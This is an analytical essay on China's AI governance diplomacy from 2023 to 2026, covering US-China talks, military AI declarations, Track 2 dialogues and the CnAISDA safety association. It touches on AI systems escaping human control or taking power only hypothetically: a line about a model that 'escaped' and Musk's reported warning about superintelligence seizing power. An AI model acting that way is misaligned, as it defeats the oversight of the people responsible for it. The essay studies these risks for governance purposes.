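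In July 2023, Zhang Jun told the Security Council that people must be able to press the stop button on AI. If Beijing wanted that for AI in general, it should have found the deactivation clause in the US declaration on military AI easy to accept. The most likely obstacle was that Washington had written the declaration, since Chinese scholars had already warned against letting the United States define "responsible" military AI.

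A second conference followed in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries endorsed its "blueprint for action", a more specific text than the Hague statement. China sent a representative but did not endorse the blueprint. Its foreign ministry said afterwards that China would stay open and constructive, and pointed to Xi's Initiative as the statement of its views.

The Seoul blueprint called on states to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use such weapons, so China can't have objected to the basic idea. It may have disliked the word "informing", which could also cover early-warning systems and intelligence analysis. Or it may have preferred to make the commitment to an equal power rather than as one of sixty signatories.

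The third conference took place in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing text. China and the United States both refused, so Beijing could not have been worried about an American-led group moving ahead without it.

China did not always vote with the majority at the UN either. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to have the secretary-general collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. China was one of eleven states that abstained. It preferred to keep the subject in the Geneva talks under the UN's conventional weapons treaty, where decisions need consensus and any state, including a large military power, can block them.

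China's definition of the weapons it would ban is also narrow. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. The definition would therefore exclude any weapon that a person could stop, no matter how autonomously it selected targets.

### Joining where invited, building where not

A government that mainly feared exclusion would likely join the forums that were open to it and build alternatives to the rest. Much of what China did in 2023 fits this pattern. It attended the summits in The Hague and at Bletchley, and it responded to the G7's Hiroshima process with a BRICS group and a set of principles.

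China's refusals to sign in Seoul and Spain are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that it feared exclusion. A delegate can influence a text and learn what others plan without signing, so a state may value taking part even when it rejects the result. But this defense makes the view harder to test. If signing and refusing to sign are both treated as signs that China feared exclusion, only declining an invitation to attend could count against it.

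In March 2024 the United States held the first meeting of the states that had endorsed its declaration on military AI, to discuss how to put it into practice. China could have taken part fully by endorsing the declaration, which is not binding, but chose not to. Its fear of exclusion was evidently weaker than its reluctance to follow an American lead or accept even non-binding limits on its armed forces.

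The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on the subject. The United States, Japan and several other non-European countries helped negotiate it, but China did not. Beijing proposed no rival treaty and seems to have given this one little public attention. That is odd if it feared binding rules written in its absence, though the convention binds only the states that join it.

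China proposed the Shanghai organisation, its most ambitious alternative, in 2025. By then it had signed the Paris summit statement, and UN members were negotiating a panel and dialogue in which it was sure of a place. Its fear of exclusion should therefore have been falling, which is a further problem for the view that this fear drove the proposal. Beijing may have wanted to guard against exclusion from future groups, but a wish for discourse power explains the timing more easily.

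China seems to have preferred forums that it could lead or where it could block decisions, and to have avoided texts that might restrain its military. This explains more of the cases than fear of exclusion does. For civilian AI in 2023, however, both explanations predict nearly the same conduct, so that year's record alone cannot distinguish between them.

These forums offer less evidence that China's policymakers were concerned about frontier AI risk. The G7 and the ten countries that backed testing at Bletchley produced the most detailed civilian safety texts of 2023, but China was in neither group, so we can infer little about its fears from its absence. China was free to shape the BRICS group, the July 2024 resolution and the Shanghai organisation, so these are more informative. All three mention safety or risk, but China gave none of them the job of testing dangerous models.

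### Talks with the United States

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. According to the White House, both leaders accepted that advanced AI carries risks their governments should deal with and that AI systems should be made safer. China's account mentioned only a government dialogue on AI.

China had reasons to accept the talks whatever it thought of the dangers of AI. Its diplomats would meet the Americans as equals, in talks that could not go ahead without them, and could raise the chip controls directly.

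US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The White House sent its senior director for technology and national security, and the State Department sent its envoy for emerging technology. The foreign ministry department that handles North America led China's team, according to Asia Society. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested about US restrictions and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

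Beijing's choice of a regional department suggests that it saw the talks largely as a matter of relations with Washington. But Asia Society regards the American team as generalists too, and blames the channel's collapse after the change of US president mainly on both sides' lack of technical expertise and authority. In June 2026, Asia Society still counted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

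The talks resumed that year. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no statement for at least several weeks. So Beijing was more eager for the talks, or at least more willing to say so. In July, former US officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials could want the same insight into the United States, even if they feared neither the technology nor exclusion.

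Asia Society had predicted that where each government placed the China-US dialogue on AI would show how it understood the problem. The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced it in the same briefing as tariff cuts and a new investment council.

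Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue".

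Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, this goes well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

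It would also mean that Xi accepted a principle from Trump similar to those in the texts China had refused to sign in Seoul and Spain, though those texts were longer and more specific. Still, China has twice made its clearest commitments on military AI to the American president in person.

Beijing evidently still objected to groups that left it out, even as its talks with Washington progressed. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles", according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

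### Shared risks and rivalry

American officials have long complained that Beijing uses talks on shared dangers as leverage in other disputes. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military contacts. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, said suspending the climate talks punished the world, not the United States. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over US weapons sales to Taiwan. On this view, the protests about chips in Geneva followed the same pattern, and any channel for AI emergencies may close when relations are at their worst.

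Chinese officials reply that cooperation cannot survive in isolation. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told Kerry in 2021 that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert. Officials add that Washington put rivalry first when it restricted the chips China's AI industry depended on. This argument has some merit. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to chips again on 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to keep its lead.

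The American complaint may be fair as a criticism of Chinese diplomacy, but it is poor evidence that Chinese leaders don't fear AI. Chinese leaders suspended talks on nuclear weapons too, and few people would conclude that they don't fear nuclear war. A government can believe in a danger and still use talks about it as leverage, especially if it thinks the other side is equally frightened.

Both governments have also dismissed warnings about AI as a trick. In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the US company Anthropic drew wide attention to the risk of extinction, Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of "fearmongering" to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both reactions and says the rhetoric had cooled by Xi's visit to Washington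 later that month.

Some Chinese commentators now accept the separation that Wang rejected. Writing for Yicai in November 2026, Zhang Rui proposed strict limits on exchanges over military AI and advanced chip design, and listed subjects open to cooperation, beginning with AI safety and crisis communication. China and the United States would keep competing over chips and models. Zhang also wanted them to cooperate within the UN, because most countries cared more about affordable access and a part in making the rules than about choosing between American and Chinese technology.

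Other Chinese aims for the dialogue combined concerns about AI risk and exclusion. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks and set out three possible topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). First, it wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as a severe loss of control. Second, it wanted them to decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if they fail to. Third, it wanted China to take a full part in discussions of AI and more countries to have a say.

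The first two topics are more specific about loss of control than anything Chinese diplomats proposed in 2023. They would also put China at some disadvantage, since it would have to tell a rival when one of its own models escaped. Whether Beijing would accept such duties is still unknown. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By then, the United States had only a voluntary federal process for government testing, and China's compulsory tests still covered mainly content.

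## Interviews, private talks and China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Official statements and votes show what China's government was willing to say and do in public. Some outsiders heard more in private, mostly from Chinese experts and occasionally from officials. Many of these outsiders had something to gain from reporting that the conversations had gone well.

### Tsinghua and Brookings

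CISS, the Tsinghua security centre that Fu Ying leads, began a Track 2 dialogue with Brookings on AI in national security in October 2019. The two teams had met fourteen times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The American side included former officials such as Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defence for policy in the Biden administration (Brookings transcript, 2025).

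The fullest account of the early meetings comes from the organisers. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, Kahl and Ryan Hass wrote that both sides wanted AI-enabled weapons to operate under human oversight and comply with the laws of war. Both also held that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams had started a glossary, with entries such as "autonomy and automation" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their governments had published and did not try to agree on common ones.

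These talks began three years before ChatGPT was released, so the Chinese participants can't have joined them to get into the forums of 2023. But they were worried about malfunctioning weapons and escalating crises, which a military planner could fear without expecting any AI system to escape human control.

Hass and Kahl had an interest in presenting the dialogue as useful. Two private foundations paid for it, and the essay appeared just before the first official talks, when the organisers wanted their own dialogue to continue alongside them. Hass and Kahl wrote that they had worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. Seven months after the essay, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control over nuclear weapons, in terms similar to those the two teams had agreed. The dialogue may have made that easier, but the United States had already adopted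 the principle as policy in 2022.

R. David Edelman, another American participant, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That freedom makes the talks productive but hard to use as evidence, because a Chinese expert can voice a fear that no official shares. Edelman said the Chinese side had raised the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but he did not say when they did so.

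An unnamed participant in another series of talks, on military AI, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the Chinese side had perhaps wanted to discuss only "big picture principles" until their counterparts persuaded them to go into detail. The participant also recalled a Chinese official proposing a "75% safety level" for weapons, but could not tell whether the official was joking. Such uncertainty, even from someone in the room, is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from single remarks.

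### The Geneva meetings

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024).

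The sources were anonymous. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* quotes a negotiator who was present as saying that the organisers had briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand. Firstpost wrote that the governments had given their "support", which is a stronger claim. The three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment. China's embassy in London said only that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance and develop norms based on "broad consensus".

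One source said there was "no way" to set international standards on AI safety without agreement among this group. People who attend private talks tend to think them important, and frontier companies had a commercial interest in helping to write the standards. The Chinese experts gained access to developers whose products were not sold in China.

If Chinese officials knew about the meetings and let them go ahead, they saw some value in them. They might have wanted to reduce the danger of AI, influence the standards or learn what the leading laboratories were doing. Prestige is an unlikely motive, since the meetings were secret. The two summaries also differ on what worried the participants. Il Sole 24 Ore mentions existential risks to humanity, while Firstpost names misinformation and threats to social cohesion, which are closer to the concerns of China's internet regulator.

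### What visitors heard in Beijing

Henry Kissinger, the 100-year-old former US secretary of state, met Xi in Beijing on 20 July 2023. He had spent much of his last years warning about AI and had co-written a book on it. That October, he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China should work together to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The article was advice to the two governments, so it is poor evidence of what Xi believed. If Kissinger gave Xi the same warning in July, Xi heard it from an American whom Chinese leaders respected, three months before he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi may have been alarmed by the warning or merely polite about it. Kissinger's reputation rested on the opening to China, so he had a personal stake in the idea that the two governments could still work together.

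Elon Musk visited China at the end of May 2023 and met several ministers. The Washington Times reported that he later told US lawmakers he knew China was interested in joining an international framework for AI rules. He was probably right, since China's generative AI measures, nearly final by then, commit China to helping write such rules.

That summer Musk also said he had warned Chinese officials that a superintelligent AI could take power from the Party, and that the argument had seemed to register. It was a shrewd argument because it presents loss of control as a threat to political security, which the Party fears. But Musk did not name the officials, and he was not a neutral witness. Tesla's largest factory is in Shanghai, so he had reason to speak well of his hosts. He was also calling for AI regulation at home while starting his own AI company.

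These accounts come from people who wanted the two countries to talk, and none quotes a named Chinese official on the danger of losing control of AI. They show that Chinese leaders and experts heard the warnings in 2023 and were willing to discuss them. Musk reported that the Chinese wanted to take part in making rules, which slightly favors the explanation that they feared exclusion.

### A network without China

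Britain and the United States founded the first two AI safety institutes (AISIs) around the time of the Bletchley summit. AISIs are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for dangerous capabilities. Britain's institute, for example, planned to test whether a model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. The EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada later set up similar bodies. China did not sign the statement in which governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 committed to linking the institutes in a network.

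The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the ten initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Individual Chinese experts joined some meetings, but China had no formal place.

Observers offered several guesses about why. Chinese agencies might have been slow to create an unfamiliar kind of body, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials might have feared that they would found an institute and still not be invited. DigiChina found the actual reason unclear.

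*Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, gives some evidence that China was not absent simply because it had no institute. The hosts invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institutes either, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. The hosts could therefore have invited China if they had wanted to, which also makes it harder to believe the later Chinese claim that China had stayed out by choice.

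Chinese delegates at the Paris summit three months later saw it as exclusion, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several events there. They thought the Biden administration had used the network to standardise the testing of AI models within the West, creating a regulatory system that left China out. This is one of the few direct reports of what a Chinese delegation thought about exclusion, though the author names nobody and was writing in 2025, when Chinese officials had more to complain about than in 2023.

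### How China got its counterpart

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed account of the Chinese response. It examines how China came to have an equivalent of the AISIs, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Scott Singer works at the Carnegie Endowment, and Elmgren and Guest research AI governance.

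In their account, a small group of Chinese experts brought the idea of an AI safety institute back from abroad. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. In 2023 they signed international warnings, and at Bletchley they saw two governments create institutes to address it. The new institutes gave them a model to copy and an argument that officials would understand, which was that China would need its own body to talk to the others.

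The first public sign of interest in a Chinese AI safety institute came in June 2024, at the Beijing Academy's annual conference. Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the idea, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for such an institute. Later that month, the Third Plenum's instruction to set up oversight of AI safety encouraged people who hoped the leadership would agree.

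Several groups then competed for the role. Shanghai launched a local safety body in July, and Beijing launched another in September, led by Zeng Yi. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with Britain's institute in October. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. In a speech at the UN in September, Zeng showed a slide with nearly the same name that the national body eventually took. Months then passed without an announcement of a national body.

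Elmgren and Guest, writing during that silence, thought that the competition and pride were both obstacles. China wanted to lead in AI governance, and they thought copying an institution that Britain and the United States had invented would not look like leadership. Copying it and still being refused entry to what they called a "Western-led club" would be worse. A government that feared exclusion might found an institute to gain entry, or delay founding one to avoid a snub, so neither the delay nor the eventual launch clearly shows whether China had that fear.

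CnAISDA finally appeared on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit. Xue Lan chaired the event, and Yao and Tegmark spoke. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a report from Xue's institute, Xue described the new body as China's equivalent of an AISI that would represent China in talks with the others. Xue also presented it as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which gave it a respectable Chinese origin.

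### How CnAISDA is built

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions. They are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The local bodies that had competed for the national role are not members, though Zeng takes part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Singer and colleagues think a coalition let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others. Canada, France and India had made similar choices.

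CCID is the oddest member, since it has little to do with AI safety. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates bodies such as the national semiconductor association. It may be there to provide administrative help or to represent development interests.

The comparison with Britain's institute shows how little CnAISDA had of its own when the study appeared.

| | Britain's institute | CnAISDA, June 2025 |
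|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Coalition of existing institutions |
| Budget | £50 million a year at its founding | None visible |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | None visible |
| Testing of frontier models | Yes | None of its own, though some members do it |
| Main work | Testing, research and international cooperation | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website existed only in English. The word "safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in Chinese (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络). Singer and colleagues suggest that this was deliberate, to emphasize safety to foreigners and development to people in China.

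Its relationship with the state was also unclear. Fu Ying wrote in the South China Morning Post that experts had set it up with government support, and AI Frontiers reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission later confirmed this. If the state's economic planners back it, it could gain influence, but they are also the officials with the most reason to worry about slowing the industry.

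In a document that CnAISDA shared in Paris, its members went further than Chinese diplomats had in 2023. They wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". They also wanted the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. The Chinese version is slightly weaker because it includes early warning (预警) but not thresholds. Both versions make the UN the central platform for discussion and give the AISIs an active part, so the members were asking for a place in the Western network without abandoning Beijing's preferred venue.

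Fu's article is in tension with the aim of curbing dangerous models. She defended open-source AI, in which Chinese companies were strong, against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She accepted that open models were easier to misuse but argued that openness helped people find problems. Even an early warning, though, would come too late to withdraw a model that others had already downloaded.

### Whose concern?

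Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts behind CnAISDA "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophe, while the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They describe the association as "a passport to important conversations" for the leadership.

The judgement about the experts rests on a long public record. Yao, for instance, told the Shanghai conference in July 2024 that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The timing of the launch also supports the judgement. France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, and the Paris summit had turned towards investment. The Chinese experts could easily have dropped the subject too, but they put existential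 risk in their founding document.

The judgement about the government is more of an inference from what it chose to build. A leadership that mainly feared dangerous AI would probably have funded testers and given them authority over Chinese companies. CnAISDA roughly provided a group of respected people to represent China, which is all the leadership needed if it mainly wanted a seat in global AI governance. But officials who were moderately worried might also have started with something cheap. Singer and colleagues allow for this, and thought Xi's remarks on AI risk in April 2025 might show the experts' influence.

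The interviews have several weaknesses as evidence. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many were officials and how many were experts describing what officials thought. Chinese academics who talk to foreign researchers about AI safety are also likely to care about it more than their colleagues do. Suppose that one Chinese policy specialist in ten fears loss of control, and that those who do are five times as likely to give an interview. The share of interviewees with that fear would then be

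(0.1 × 5) ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36 per cent.

With these invented numbers, the researchers would hear the fear more than three times as often as it occurs, and the real bias surely runs in the same direction. It affects the finding about the government less, because the interviewees had every reason to say that officials shared their fears, yet the study attributes the government's support mostly to something else.

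The group of people who study these contacts is also small. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and so has a professional interest in their success. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG, people from Carnegie and Brookings took part in CnAISDA's launch. Such access makes a study like Singer's possible but also makes it harder to be blunt about one's hosts, though the study openly discusses the missing budget.

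Hindsight is a greater difficulty for anyone asking about 2023. Singer and colleagues started from a successful launch and looked for what had led to it, so Bletchley appears as a turning point. If the rival bidders had blocked each other, the same events might look like a few conferences with no result. People interviewed in 2025 may also remember their aims of 2023 as clearer than they were. The study is good evidence that some Chinese experts used the new institutes to advance a cause they already had, but much weaker evidence of why China's government sent a vice minister to Bletchley before any of this had started.

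### CnAISDA up to late 2026

The newsletter Geopolitechs dismissed CnAISDA from the start as a loose network without a secretariat and "not even a concrete organization". Its author thought that Beijing either had not decided what to do about AI safety or preferred to leave things as they were.

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, CnAISDA held panels with foreign experts on topics such as the risks from AI agents and ways to verify international agreements. It also reissued the Chinese industry's voluntary safety commitments under its own name. That October, AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget and had "taken little substantive action" on global risks. The United States had made cooperation harder in March 2025 by putting the Beijing Academy, a CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist.

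The association was much less visible at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a smaller and quieter Chinese delegation than in Paris, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026) does not mention CnAISDA, although one of the institute's researchers attended a session at the summit on the science of frontier AI safety.

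Its experts kept up their foreign contacts. In March 2026 they joined a meeting in Beijing with the Safe AI Forum, whose researchers presented designs for international agreements on extreme risks, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). The forum also helps organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the fifth meeting, in London that April, the participants warned that within a year people with limited technical skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

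In July CnAISDA organised a closed evening meeting at the Shanghai conference on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea. Yao said frontier AI posed three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. Xue and others presented work on measuring national AI capability and on safety benchmarks, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The topics were more technical than those in Paris, but CnAISDA was still mainly bringing people together.

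*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the differing impressions of two American analysts who attended that conference. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information. At the AI companies, Graylin found loss of control "largely absent" from the priorities, and developers treated safety as obeying the rules. Paul Triolo saw a maturing network in which Shanghai built the tools for testing models and Beijing worked out which risks to test for. Triolo argued that foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was had been asking the wrong question, because the Chinese government prefers to spread such work over many bodies.

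The two accounts can be reconciled because they mostly describe different groups. Graylin was describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mostly describing the safety institutes, where Graylin also saw growing attention to loss of control. Whether a visitor that week concluded that China was worried about losing control of AI could depend on which group they met. Triolo also acknowledged a gap between testing skill and legal authority. There was little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable tester in the network, had any legal right to examine a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before its release.
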